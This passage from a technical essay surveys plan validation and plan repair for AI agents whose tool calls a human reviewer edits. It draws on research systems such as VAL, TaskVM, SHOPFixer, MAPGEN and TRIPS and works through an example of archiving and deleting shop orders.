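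Links describe the plan as it stands, and fixing one broken link can break another. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) gives an example from a planning tool for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that failed on arrival in 2003. An operator's plan used a microscope to photograph a rock, and VAL reported that the microscope was neither focused nor in position. VAL's advice generally specifies the condition that must become true, but not which action should achieve it. Here the tool added a focusing step and an arm movement, but the arm then moved while another camera was taking a close-up that required the arm to stay still. The tool resolved this conflict by moving the close-up 99 seconds earlier and delaying three other actions by 66 seconds.

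The final plan passed, but it failed when Howey and colleagues ran it starting with a nearly empty battery, because the instruments drew too much power too early in the day. Whether a plan is valid therefore depends on the starting state as well as the goal.

### The cost of checking

Once someone has written the conditions down, a program can quickly check a complete sequence of actions against them. It visits each step once, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the length of the plan. An agent could run this check after every edit.

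Checking is harder when the plan also has to follow a hierarchy. Like Playbook, hierarchical task network (HTN) planning breaks a broad task into smaller ones. It applies rules called methods until only runnable actions are left. A sequence of actions is a solution only if it can run and the methods can produce it from the original task.

The second requirement is useful because some aims are hard to express as a final state. *Hierarchical Planning through Propositional Logic* (Behnke, 2019) gives the example of going to a conference. The traveller ends up where they started, with less money, so a goal that described only the final state would leave out the purpose of the trip.

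A hierarchy can also reveal steps that an edit has made unnecessary. In another of Behnke's examples, a user asks to cut a plank with an electric saw instead of a hand saw. If the planner replaces only the sawing action, the plan may lack the step that puts a battery in the saw, which a simulation would catch. The plan may also keep the steps that prepared the hand saw. A simulation would miss these because they don't prevent any other step from running, but sensible methods for electric sawing would not produce them.

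Behnke reports that verifying a changed plan against a hierarchy is NP-complete if the user supplies only the actions. Roughly, a program can quickly check a proposed account of how the methods produce those actions, but no known algorithm finds a valid one quickly in every case. Letting the planner change other steps to suit the edit makes the problem even harder. If those changes are unlimited, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

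If every method in the hierarchy fixes the order of its tasks, verifying a plan takes polynomial time, and a program can do it much as it would parse a sentence. *The Boundaries of Tractability in Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) shows that verification can be NP-hard when some orders are left open, even if no broad tasks remain to be broken down. The same action may serve several tasks, and the program has to work out which occurrence belongs to which task. If the plan includes that information, checking a network with no broad tasks left takes linear time. An agent that recorded which part of the job each tool call served would therefore make its edited plans easier to check.

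These are worst-case results, and they are no obstacle for a four-step plan. The shop's difficulty is getting someone to write down *saved*(2024).

### Checking the world instead of the plan

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should edit the outcome they want rather than the agent's steps. Users care about what happens to their calendars, files and bookings, and a list of steps has no place to record what must stay the same. If a user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but an already booked flight should not.

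Their prototype, TaskVM, works with agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. It represents a task as a contract with three parts: the desired state *D*, the preserved facts *K* and the observed state *O*, which comes from what the applications currently show on the screen. The task counts as done under this condition, where ⊨ means "satisfies":

Valid ⟺ (*O* ⊨ *D*) ∧ (*O* ⊨ *K*)

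Users edit the desired values, and the agent works out which clicks would produce them. The interface shows the desired and observed values side by side, so users should be able to tell a requested change from a completed one.

A separate verifier decides whether the agent has finished, using fresh screenshots and none of the agent's reasoning. It checks for visible evidence that the agent made the change and that the protected fields still show their old values. In the experiments, the verifier and the agent ran on the same model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two could make the same mistakes.

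The formula covers goal achievement and preservation, but only at the moment of observation. It does not test whether the remaining steps can run, and it is applied to the agent's actions only after they have happened. In the shop's case, the verifier could at best report that 5,000 orders had disappeared. TaskVM separately labels some actions as irreversible, but the contract by itself would not stop the deletion. A screenshot of the spreadsheet's first page can show that the archive opens, but not that it holds 12,000 orders.

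The benchmark results are encouraging but weak evidence for TaskVM. It met every applicable condition in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that wrote a plan first, all using the same model. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. It passed six tasks that the direct agent failed and failed three that the direct agent passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tasks also came from TaskVM's own design, which may have favoured it. No system passed any of the three tasks built around an irreversible action, the kind that matters most for the deletion.

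In a study of 37 people who each used both TaskVM and a chat interface, participants felt more in control with TaskVM, but there is little evidence that they had more control. They trusted TaskVM more (5.5 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and felt better able to correct the agent. But the software was replaying recorded runs, so the study could not show whether TaskVM made a live agent more reliable. By the end of the task, participants' own interventions were correct in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. Participants answered more questions about the state of the applications correctly with TaskVM, but only eight people answered these questions with both interfaces, and the difference was not significant.

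### Why the plan is still worth editing

Other designers let people edit the plan itself. Plover, for example, lets users revise an agent's upcoming steps but keeps the completed ones as a fixed record. One argument for this approach is that people often care about how the agent does something, and the final state may not show that. The shop wants the agent to check the archive *before* deleting the orders. If the agent deleted them first, then checked the archive and the file happened to open, the database and the archive would look exactly the same.

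Behnke argues that requests to change a plan should be able to refer to actions and their order as well as to states. A user might ask that sanding always follow cutting. Behnke expresses such requests in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a whole sequence, such as that something holds "always" or "at some later point". It can also express preservation, because "*K* always holds" is one of its simplest formulas.

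Plans have another advantage when an action is irreversible, because a program can simulate a plan before anything runs. Observing the world can only confirm the damage after it has happened.

The cutoff edit leaves the reviewer's goal unclear, and here editing the desired state does have one clear benefit. In a state contract, the reviewer would have to change either what the archive should contain or what the database should no longer contain, and that choice would show what they meant by the new date.

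As Yang and colleagues say, the two approaches can work together. A reviewer could edit the steps while the system kept a list of facts that every version of the plan must preserve. For the shop, I would want the plan to ensure that the check comes before the deletion, and the preserved facts to ensure that no order disappears.

### When the edit is right and the model is wrong

An edit can fail the check and still be good, because the reviewer may know something the system's model leaves out. Suppose the storage system automatically creates a shortcut from the old path to the new one. The path edit then works, and the validator rejects it only because nobody listed the shortcut among the effects of the export.

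Lin and Bercher study the general case, in which a user says a sequence of actions should work but the sequence fails in the model. They ask whether at most *k* changes to the model would make the sequence work. Each change removes a precondition from an action, removes a fact from its delete list, or adds a fact to its add list.

If the program may only remove preconditions and deletions, it can find the answer in polynomial time. For preconditions alone, it steps through the plan and removes each precondition that fails. If it may also add effects, the problem becomes NP-complete. An action can appear at several points in the plan, and a new effect applies at all of them, so finding the fewest additions means finding the smallest set of actions whose new effects satisfy every unmet precondition.

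An easy change to the model can be dangerous. With the cutoff edit, the validator rejects the plan because *saved*(2024) is missing. A program that looked for the smallest change to the model could remove *saved*(2024) from the preconditions of the deletion. That single change is quick to find and makes the plan valid, but it also removes the only condition that protects the 5,000 orders.

The reviewer may have narrowed the export to avoid a duplicate, because another job had already archived the 2024 orders last month. In that case the reviewer was right, and the deletion's precondition is also correct. The mistake is in the initial state, which should have included *saved*(2024), so the initial state should be changed rather than the action.

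The validator cannot tell these explanations apart, because each would make the plan pass. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, by Lin, Grastien and Bercher, describes how to repair a model automatically, but the method assumes a plan that is already known to be valid. A reviewer who changed one date on one tool call has not confirmed that the deletion two steps later is valid. The system can still use the missing condition to ask, "Are the 2024 orders archived somewhere else?" If they are, the system can correct its record of the world and continue with the edited plan; otherwise, the plan needs repair.

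## Repairing the rest of the plan

If nobody has archived the 2024 orders elsewhere, the shop's agent can't run the edited plan as it stands. Something besides the reviewer's date has to change, and the agent needs a way to determine which steps it may change.

Planning researchers have worked on this problem for decades, but they have mostly focused on accidents, such as a rover losing a sample or a shipment failing to arrive. After an accident, the planner should return to what it was originally going to do, but a reviewer may have edited the plan to prevent exactly that.

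### Repair and replanning

A planner with a broken plan can *replan*, discarding the plan and searching for a new one from the current state, or *repair* the plan, adapting it until it is valid again. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two in *Plan stability*, using a repair method they built on an existing planner called LPG. Repair kept more of the old plan than replanning did, and it could also produce the new plan faster.

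That version of LPG could respond only to changes made before the plan started running. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, extended it to handle disturbances during a run. They tested it alongside their own repair program, SHOPFixer, on more than 700 problems about manufacturing orders, planetary rovers and satellites. Each disturbance stopped a later step from running or kept the plan from reaching its goal. With both programs, repaired plans stayed closer to the originals than replanned ones did. Repair also saved a lot of time with SHOPFixer, but with LPG it was clearly faster than replanning only on the manufacturing problems. On most of the rover problems, LPG took about 0.02 seconds either way.

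Stability probably matters more than speed to someone who has just edited a plan, because they have already read the other steps and don't have to reread any that stay the same. Goldman and colleagues say that radical changes in response to trivial problems confuse users. An agent that chooses each tool call afresh in effect replans after every step, and nothing in that process makes it more likely to keep the plan the reviewer saw.

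### Counting what changed

To compare repairs, Fox and colleagues needed a measure of how far a new plan is from an old one. They counted the steps that appear in only one of the two plans:

*D*(*P*, *P*′) = |*P* \ *P*′| + |*P*′ \ *P*|

The first term is the number of steps removed and the second is the number added. If a plan contains the same step twice, each occurrence counts. Changing a step's argument adds 2 to the distance, because it counts as one removal and one addition. The cutoff edit alone therefore puts the edited plan at a distance of 2 from the original.

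Here are three ways to repair the shop's plan after that edit:

- *Repair A* changes the deletion's cutoff to 1 January 2024, so the 5,000 orders from 2024 stay in the database.
- *Repair B* keeps the deletion as it was and adds a second export before the check, which appends the 2024 orders to the same file.
- *Repair C* changes the first export's cutoff back to 1 January 2025.

| Repair | Distance from the original plan | Distance from the edited plan |
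|---|---|---|
| A: delete fewer orders | 4 | 2 |
| B: export the 2024 orders too | 3 | 1 |
| C: undo the edit | 0 | 2 |

An agent that stays as close as possible to its original plan will choose repair C, which cancels the reviewer's edit. A method designed for accidents should do this, since the original plan was valid and the edit broke it. If the agent instead stays as close as possible to the edited plan, it will choose repair B. That is right if the reviewer wanted the 2024 orders in a separate export, but wrong if they wanted those orders to stay in the database.

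The edit therefore has to be a hard constraint, which no repair may break even to stay closer to the old plan. As in the constraint meaning of an edit, the repaired plan must contain *a*′ and not *a*, which rules out repair C.

It also means that we can measure from either the original plan or the edited one, provided that *a* appears once in the original and *a*′ doesn't appear there at all. Any repair that obeys the constraint lacks *a* and contains *a*′, so it is exactly 2 further from the original plan than from the edited one. Both starting points therefore rank the permitted repairs in the same order.

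The constraint leaves repairs A and B, and distance isn't a good way to choose between them. Under the goal as the agent first read it, A isn't a valid plan, so B is the right choice whatever its distance. If the goal is to keep the 2024 orders in the database, A is the only valid plan of the three. Once someone has settled the goal, distance isn't needed to choose between A and B, although it can still discourage the agent from making unrelated changes, such as renaming the file.

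Plan repair methods usually take the goal as given. Fox and colleagues allowed for changing goals, but the planner has to know the new goal, and the cutoff edit doesn't show what it is. Goldman and colleagues left goal changes out of SHOPFixer, partly because they had no good way to measure the size of such a change.

### What the distance misses

Even the preference for repair B over repair A depends on details that the reviewer would hardly notice. B adds only one step because the export tool can append to an existing file. If it couldn't, the agent would have to create a second file, check it and email it to finance. That would add three steps and make repair A closer to the edited plan. If the agent counts a changed argument as one change instead of two, the original versions of A and B tie.

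| How the agent counts | A, from the edited plan | B, from the edited plan |
|---|---|---|
| Steps added and removed; B appends to the same file | 2 | 1 |
| The same, but a changed argument counts once | 1 | 1 |
| Steps added and removed; B needs a second file | 2 | 3 |

Goldman and colleagues also object to how the distance treats arguments, since it is the same whether a plan swaps one truck for another or swaps the truck for a boat. They prefer a measure based on file compression, in which two plans are close if they take up little more space compressed together than one does compressed alone.

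Choosing the repair with the smallest distance can also favor a clumsy workaround. After the path edit, step 1 writes the archive to a new folder, but steps 2 and 4 still look in the old one. The obvious repair updates both steps and is at a distance of 4 from the edited plan. If the agent has a tool for copying files, it could instead copy the archive back to the old folder, at a distance of 1. The plan would run, but the archive would again be in the folder the reviewer had moved it from.

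The distance also ignores the order of the steps. A plan that deletes the orders and then exports them has a distance of zero from the original, even though nothing would be left to export. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, proposed a measure that accounts for order and outcome. They find the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, count the steps left over in both plans, and divide by the total number of steps in the two plans. Moving the deletion to the front of the shop's plan gives a difference of 2 out of 8, or 0.25.

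They then compare the states that the two plans should produce, and divide the number of facts that differ by the number of facts in the model. Their overall score is

*PP* = 1 − *α*·*D*ₚ − (1 − *α*)·*D*ₛ

where *D*ₚ is the difference between the plans, *D*ₛ is the difference between the final states, and *α* sets the balance between them, with 0.5 as the default. A score of 1 means that the plans match completely.

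Suppose the shop's model has six facts: whether the orders from 2023 and earlier are in the database, whether the 2024 orders are in the database, whether each of these two groups is in the archive, whether the file opens, and whether finance has it. Compared with the original plan, repair B scores 0.83 and repair A scores 0.58. B looks even better when judged by outcome, because it ends in the same state as the original plan.

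A measure in *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) gives the opposite result. It counts the facts that differ between the start and the end of a plan, without comparing the plan to an earlier one. Repair A changes four of the six facts and B changes all six. If the model had separate facts for each order, B would change 10,000 more of them than A, because it moves 5,000 more orders from the database to the archive. The measure favours A whether or not the reviewer wants the 2024 orders gone, and only the goal can correct that, even though less disruption seems like a good principle for a job that deletes things.

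Comparing final states does show that the reviewer's edit has no effect on the outcome of repair B. The plan contains the edited export, as the hard constraint requires, but the second export makes up the difference. This can be fine, for example if the reviewer was splitting a large export because the file tool times out. But when a repaired plan ends in the same state as the original plan, the agent has a good reason to ask the reviewer before it continues.

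### Building the edit into the problem

LPG tries to stay close to the old plan but doesn't guarantee the closest possible one. Saetti and Scala presented the first method with that guarantee in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022). The method compiles, or translates, the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with numerical penalties. Reusing a step from the old plan carries no penalty, and adding any other step carries a penalty of 1. Once the new plan is complete, each unused old step adds another 1. The total is the distance *D*, so a planner that minimises it finds the most stable plan.

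But the guarantee covers only the distance. If the agent gives this method its original plan and goal, the method returns repair C every time.

Behnke and colleagues describe techniques that could prevent this. To force an action into a plan, they give it an extra effect that no other action has and add a last step that needs this effect. To keep an action out, they remove it from the available actions. Before weighting the steps, an agent could force in the 2024 export and remove the 2025 one. The result would still be an ordinary planning problem, so the planner should then find the closest plan that respects the edit. It could still return repair B, since the second export is a different action from the one the reviewer removed.

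### How hard it is to change a plan

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that adapting a plan can be at least as hard as making one from scratch. They studied *conservative* modification, in which the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible. Given a new problem, an old plan and a number *r*, the question is whether some plan solves the new problem and keeps at least *r* of the old steps.

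Keeping as much as possible of the old plan, called conservative modification, is in general as hard as planning from scratch. Both are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly a huge amount of time. But Nebel and Koehler also proved that for some restricted planning problems, a program can make a new plan in polynomial time, while conservative modification is NP-complete. This holds even if the starting state is the same and the goal differs by a single fact. If NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, as is usually assumed, conservative modification is strictly harder than making a new plan for these restricted problems. The planner can't stop at the first plan that works, because another might keep more of the old one.

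That proof applies when the steps that survive must stay in their old order. Nebel and Koehler looked for a similar case in which order doesn't matter, but didn't find one. Order doesn't matter in Fox and colleagues' distance. Nebel and Koehler concluded that conservative modification is a bad way to save computing time, and that planners should use it only when keeping the old steps is important in itself. Keeping them is often important in itself when a person has edited the plan.

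Behnke and colleagues examined what users might ask a planner to change, and how the difficulty depends on what else the planner may alter. They considered five kinds of request, each of which someone could make about the shop's plan:

- *Add an action*: also save a list of the deleted orders.
- *Remove an action*: don't send the email.
- *Replace an action*: use an export with a 2024 cutoff, as in the cutoff edit.
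- *Change the order*: email finance before deleting anything.
- *Avoid an effect*: don't rely on step 2 to show that the file is sound, because the checking tool has a fault.

The last kind concerns the reasons behind a plan more than its steps. In the researchers' example, a rover carries two instruments that can both measure the same property of a rock. The plan uses both because each also measures something else, but it relies on the first for the property they can both measure. A scientist who suspects that a previous sample contaminated the first instrument's sensor asks the planner not to use that reading. If the plan still works with the second instrument's reading, its steps may not need to change.

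In hierarchical planning, where methods break broad tasks into smaller ones, all five requests have the same difficulty:

| What else the planner may change | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| At most *k* additions or removals of steps and ordering rules | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Anything | Undecidable |

No program can solve a NEXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time in every case. Here the difficulty comes mainly from large values of *k*. Behnke and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that a limit of about ten might cause no trouble in practice. In the undecidable case, a program that searches through all possible plans will eventually find a suitable one if it exists. If none exists, the search may never end, so the system needs a time limit or a narrower question to fall back on.

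The researchers also considered two requests that users can make before there is a plan: that it include certain actions or broad tasks, and that it avoid certain actions. Whether either request can be met is undecidable in general. Without a hierarchy, however, most of the requests take polynomial time if nothing else may change, and those that allow other changes are typically in PSPACE.

For an agent with a four-step plan, the most useful part of this work is the procedure it suggests. When a user asks for a new order, the planner should first look for a plan that changes as little else as possible. If it finds none, it should warn the user and loosen the limits. The same procedure would suit other edits. The agent would try the substituted plan first, then plans with one or two further changes, and tell the reviewer when the repair starts to affect more of the plan. It would have to keep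 the edit fixed throughout, or the search could stop at repair C.

### Three definitions of a repair

Researchers who build repair programs disagree about what a repair is. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) examined three programs that repair hierarchical plans and found that each solves a different problem.

The program Rewrite looks for a complete plan that begins with the steps already carried out and that the methods could have produced from the original task. It may change the remaining steps freely and does not try to keep them close to the original plan. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER try to change only a small part of the plan, and they may restart a failed task from the beginning. Suppose a task consists of steps *a*, *b* and *c*, and *c* becomes impossible after *b* has run. If another method performs the task as *a*′, *b*′, *c*′, SHOPFixer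 and IPyHOPPER can return the sequence *a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′. Rewrite rejects that sequence because no method produces it.

SHOPFixer is slightly stricter than IPyHOPPER. A method can have its own preconditions in addition to those of the actions it leads to. SHOPFixer requires both to hold, while IPyHOPPER checks only the actions' preconditions. IPyHOPPER can therefore find every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some that SHOPFixer can't. Rewrite can find some repairs that neither of the others can.

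The definitions would matter to the shop if nobody noticed the mismatch until the edited export had run. Assume that the shop's only method for the job is to export, check, delete and email, with a single cutoff date that the planner may choose. Rewrite has to account for the export that has already run, so it must also use the 2024 date for the deletion, which is repair A. SHOPFixer or IPyHOPPER could restart the job, export everything from before 2025 and delete it. The record would include the reviewer's export, but the agent would still carry out its original plan in full. A constraint that forbids the original export would prevent this, but one that only requires the edited export would not.

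SHOPFixer can also lose an edit made to a later step. When it repairs one task, it discards the detailed steps it had planned for the tasks that follow in the same method, then plans those tasks again. If the reviewer had changed the recipient as well as the cutoff, a repair to the deletion could restore finance as the recipient of the email. The system has to store each edit separately from the plan and apply all the edits whenever it rebuilds any part of the plan.

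Zaidins and colleagues also compared the programs' speed on the same three kinds of problem that Goldman and colleagues had used. Rewrite was often the slowest because it replans so much. Its times may partly reflect the researchers' own implementation, which they wrote because no working copy of the original was available. SHOPFixer's record of causal links helped on larger problems, while IPyHOPPER's simple simulation could be faster on small ones. For plans as short as the shop's, the choice of definition matters far more than speed.

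### Steps that other people rely on

Some planning researchers argue that a new plan should above all respect *commitments*, the things other people or agents are counting on because of the old plan. Nebel and Koehler make the related point that keeping as many old steps as possible makes sense only if dropping one has a downside. Often it has none. If the agent has told nobody about its plan, it can rearrange the steps without letting anyone down.

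One way to express this is to list the commitments and give each commitment *c* a weight *w*(*c*) for the harm that breaking it would do. The agent then looks for a valid plan that keeps this total as small as possible:

cost(*P*′) = Σ *w*(*c*), over every commitment *c* that *P*′ breaks

Suppose the agent told finance yesterday that it would send all orders from before 2025, and finance has scheduled an audit around them. Repair A breaks that commitment and repair B keeps it. Suppose instead that the shop has promised its support staff that they can look up 2024 orders in the live database until the end of the year. Now only repair B breaks the promise, even though the distances are the same in both situations.

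Preserving stability often preserves commitments too, because a plan that changes little usually disappoints few people. But a plan can keep every promise with entirely new steps, or break the only promise that matters by changing one step. Stability is easier to use because a program can calculate it from the two plans. To use commitments, someone has to record what the agent has told other people and what they have done as a result. The agent's sent messages would be a reasonable place to start, though they wouldn't show that the support staff rely on the database.

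If the reviewer's edit goes on the same list as a commitment with a large weight, a planner adding up weights could still drop it to keep enough smaller promises. Suppose the agent has promised finance and the auditors the full archive, and has promised the warehouse and the sales team that it will run only one export, because exports slow the database down. Repair A breaks the first two promises, repair B breaks the other two, and repair C breaks only the edit. If the edit weighs less than either pair of promises, C has the lowest total weight of broken commitments, so the agent restores the original export. If the edit is a hard constraint, the planner can't choose C. It can still report that A and B would each break two promises, and the reviewer can decide whether to withdraw the edit.

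## How planning systems have handled a person's changes

Most of the repair programs described so far worked on test problems. NASA's MAPGEN had to adjust plans while people were editing them, against a daily deadline. It helped plan the work of the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) describes how the program worked and where it fell short. In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program both add to and change one plan.

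For each Martian day, the team on Earth had 19.5 hours to study the latest data and prepare new commands. The scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its capacity would go unused. An operator then used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan that obeyed the flight rules, which specify how to run the rover safely. The operator had to defend this plan to scientists and mission specialists at an approval meeting, and sign off on it.

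The mission's older plan editor could only warn users after they had broken a rule. *MAPGEN* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues) gives the example of a picture that a rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. A passive editor lets the user schedule the picture for noon and then shows a warning, while MAPGEN stopped the user from dragging it past 10:30.

### A plan as a network of times

MAPGEN could do this because it stored more than a list of start times. Underneath the displayed plan was a *simple temporal network*, which consists of start times and limits on the gaps between them. If *t*ᴀ and *t*ʙ are the start times of two activities, each limit has this form:

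lowest ≤ *t*ʙ − *t*ᴀ ≤ highest

A limit in clock time has the same form, with midnight in place of *t*ᴀ. Here is an invented example with three activities, built around the picture:

- The camera heater must start 25 to 40 minutes before the picture.
- The picture must start between 10:10 and 10:30.
- The transmission to Earth must start at least 10 minutes after the picture and no later than 10:35.

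These limits have consequences that none of them states alone. If the transmission starts by 10:35 and the picture comes at least 10 minutes earlier, the picture has to start by 10:25. The last five minutes of its window are useless. A program finds all such consequences by adding up limits along chains of activities. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the largest permitted value of *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ. For every third activity *k*, the program applies this rule:

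*d*ᵢⱼ ← min(*d*ᵢⱼ, *d*ᵢₖ + *d*ₖⱼ)

The result for the example is the following set of ranges, shown beside one schedule that fits them.

| Activity | Earliest start | Latest start | Current plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 9:30 | 10:00 | 9:40 |
| Picture | 10:10 | 10:25 | 10:15 |
| Transmission | 10:20 | 10:35 | 10:30 |

Every time in a range belongs to at least one schedule that obeys all the limits. Not every combination of times works, since starting the heater at 9:30 and the picture at 10:25 would leave 55 minutes between them. But a program can choose any time from one range, recompute the other ranges, and repeat without running out of valid times. The calculation takes polynomial time.

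MAPGEN's *constrained move* relies on this property. When the user drags the picture to the right, it stops at 10:25. When the user lets go, the program moves whatever else has to move. The heater would now be 45 minutes early, so the program shifts it to 9:45 and shifts the transmission to 10:35.

This is an edit in the constraint sense, and an unusually clean example because the ranges show in advance which edits are possible. It works because the conditions are about time. A network like this could require the shop's archive check to happen before the deletion, but it can't represent which orders a file contains.

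### Where each constraint came from

MAPGEN's temporal constraints were of three kinds, which differed in their source.

- *Model constraints* came from the rover and its flight rules. For example, the rover must not move its arm while it is driving.
- *Problem-specific constraints* came from the scientists and applied to one day's plan. They might want several measurements of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes apart.
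- *Expedient constraints* came from the planner. The rule about the arm allows either activity to go first, but a simple temporal network can't express "either". The planner therefore picked an order, more or less arbitrarily, and added it to the network as another limit.

The program enforced all three kinds of constraint during an ordinary constrained move. If the planner had put the drive before the arm movement, dragging the drive later would push the arm movement later too, so the user could never place the drive after it. MAPGEN therefore offered a *super-move*, which relaxed the expedient constraints until the user had finished the move. The user could then reverse an order that nobody had asked for, while the flight rules and the scientists' requirements stayed in force.

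The same distinction would help an agent decide what an edit may override. In the shop's plan, the rule that only archived orders may be deleted is a model constraint. The requirement that finance gets the archive is specific to this request, and the name of the file is expedient. The cutoff of 1 January 2025 is harder to classify. The shop asked only for "old" orders to be removed, and the agent picked the date and treated it as part of the request. If the agent had recorded the date as its own choice, the reviewer's edit to step 1 would have been a reason to reconsider the same date in step 3. An agent that keeps its plan as plain text usually loses track of which details the user required and which it made up.

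After a change, many schedules may satisfy the network. MAPGEN chose among them by searching for a legal schedule close to a *reference schedule*, a set of preferred start times. The program updated the reference as the plan developed, so a user's change became part of the baseline. In the example, the reference time for the picture becomes 10:25 after the drag. If a scientist then requires the picture by 10:20, the program will move it to 10:20, not back to 10:15. Updating the reference avoids the problem in plan repair of undoing the edit by returning to the original plan.

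But the times in the reference schedule were only preferences, and they didn't have to be consistent with each other. MAPGEN kept a user's choice only as long as it didn't conflict with a constraint. A user who needed the picture at exactly 10:25 needed a hard constraint, which the operators entered in a separate tool.

### What the operators used and what they missed

MAPGEN offered a command to "plan everything", which filled the day with as many observations as it could. Its plans were close to optimal by that measure, but operators rarely used it. The plans had no structure that a person could easily follow, so operators struggled to explain them at the approval meeting. The plans also didn't account for many of the things that make a plan good, such as which cuts would bother the scientists least, because nobody had managed to encode them.

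Operators preferred to select a few observations, have the planner fit them into the existing plan, and repeat. The final plan was similar, but they had understood each addition as it was made. They could also suggest a rough time for a single activity, and the planner would search for a place near it. Agents that present a complete plan and ask for edits run the risk that a reviewer can change the plan without knowing why the rest of it is the way it is.

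The builders' clearest lesson was that the program needed to show users why it rejected a change. MAPGEN could produce a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that can't all hold but would be consistent if any one were removed. Suppose a scientist wants the picture to start no earlier than 10:28, but the transmission must start at least 10 minutes after the picture and no later than 10:35. These three constraints form a minimal conflict, and a user can read them and decide which one to give up.

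Real conflicts during planning could involve hundreds of constraints. Adding an activity brought in its constraints, which often clashed with orderings the planner had already chosen without them. Each activity also expanded into smaller ones with constraints of their own. Operators found the conflicts useful when editing constraints, but during plan building only the developers used them, to debug the system.

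Bresina and colleagues were working on ways to shorten these explanations. Their first step replaced the internal parts of an activity with its total duration wherever only the duration mattered. The second merged each chain of durations and daily constraints, which the operator already knew about, into a single item. On examples from the mission, the two steps typically made a conflict ten times shorter. A conflict of 300 constraints would still have about 30 items, so the researchers also proposed summarising stretches of constraints that included the planner's own ordering decisions. Because a summary can be confusing, users would be able to expand any part of it.

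Some users also asked to freeze part of the plan, either a period of time or a set of activities, while the planner worked on the rest. Others wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke constraints. MAPGEN's reasoning engine couldn't handle such a plan, so the program kept the plan consistent at all times. The builders designed a way to switch constraints off and on but never got the chance to implement it.

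### Moving activities in a broken plan

Keeping the plan consistent at all times made some simple edits awkward. Many activities couldn't overlap with the rover's communication sessions, which were fixed in advance. To move a chain of activities from after a session to before it, operators sometimes deleted the session, moved the chain and put the session back. Forgetting to put it back would have been a major mistake. *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning* (Barrett and Starbird, 2006) describes this trick and proposes a method that makes it unnecessary.

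Their program checks each constraint against the current start times and enforces only those that already hold. When the user moves activity *A*, the program updates the start of each activity *B* linked to it:

*t*ʙ ← max(*t*ᴀ + lowest, min(*t*ᴀ + highest, *t*ʙ))

If the gap between the two is still legal, *B* stays where it is. Otherwise *B* moves just far enough to make it legal.

In the earlier example, the user might place the transmission at 10:20, five minutes after the 10:15 picture instead of the required ten. The program then stops enforcing the ten-minute limit but still keeps the heater 25 to 40 minutes ahead of the picture. If the user later moves the transmission to 10:25 and updates the enforced constraints, the program enforces the limit again. It never moves anything itself to repair the broken limit.

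Users could also pin an activity to its current time or freeze the relative times of a group. Commands that rearranged several activities at once would fail if an enforced constraint forbade the result, and the user could then relax the enforcement and try again. Barrett and Starbird considered having these commands break as few constraints as possible instead, but they preferred failure because users would find it hard to predict which constraints a command would break. They left open a "repair or discard" command, which could remove activities to fix a plan, because it wasn't clear which activities the user would want to lose. They report no trial of the method, but say operators used MAPGEN's constrained moves a great deal and liked them.

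Tolerating a broken plan was reasonable for the rovers because nothing ran while the operator edited it. The plan still had to pass the approval meeting, and the team then validated the commands before sending them. An agent that pauses at one tool call and runs the edited version immediately has no such interval. The shop could let its reviewer leave the export and the deletion inconsistent for a few minutes, but the software would then have to block the deletion until the orders were safe.

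### Changes made in conversation

MAPGEN's operators mostly changed the timing of activities. A change to *what* happens is harder to interpret because it may be a change to the goal. The University of Rochester's *TRIPS* project built assistants for planning through dialogue, in which the person uses ordinary language, maps and charts. *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning* (Allen and Ferguson, 2002) explains how a prototype interpreted requests from a user planning to evacuate a fictional island before a hurricane.

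When the user says "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath", the program extracts three requirements: the old plan must contain a step that takes truck one to Bath, Bath must be removed as the destination, and Abyss must be added in its place. The program uses the first requirement to identify which part of the plan the user means and to exclude readings that make no sense.

The program then determines whether the request changes the goal or only the way of reaching it. If the item to be removed appears in the stated goal, the program changes the goal and plans again. Otherwise, it replaces the relevant steps and repairs the plan around them.

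This simple test handles the shop's recipient edit well. The edit removes "finance", which the shop named in its request, so the goal should change too. For the cutoff edit, the result depends on how the agent recorded the request. If it wrote the goal as "archive and delete orders from before 2025", the edit changes the goal, and planning again would give the deletion the 2024 date too. If it wrote "archive and delete old orders", the date is part of the solution, and the program would look for a repair that keeps the goal unchanged. The reviewer can't see which wording the agent used and probably wouldn't expect it to matter.

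TRIPS repaired a plan by trying the least disruptive strategy first. It kept all the existing steps, their order and the assumptions behind them, and looked for a way to fit in the new steps. If that failed, it reopened the task under discussion and kept everything else fixed. If that also failed, it reopened the whole plan. The first strategy was enough in the great majority of cases when users extended a plan.

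The planner sometimes missed plans that existed. Allen and Ferguson accepted this as long as the person and the program could keep working towards a plan together. Untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful evacuation plan, but they were generally no faster than with a human partner who had the same information. The prototype could make only a limited range of modifications. When users proposed an action without ever mentioning its purpose, it often failed because it couldn't interpret their later changes, and the purpose is also missing when a reviewer edits one field of a tool call.

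### Sketches and overrides

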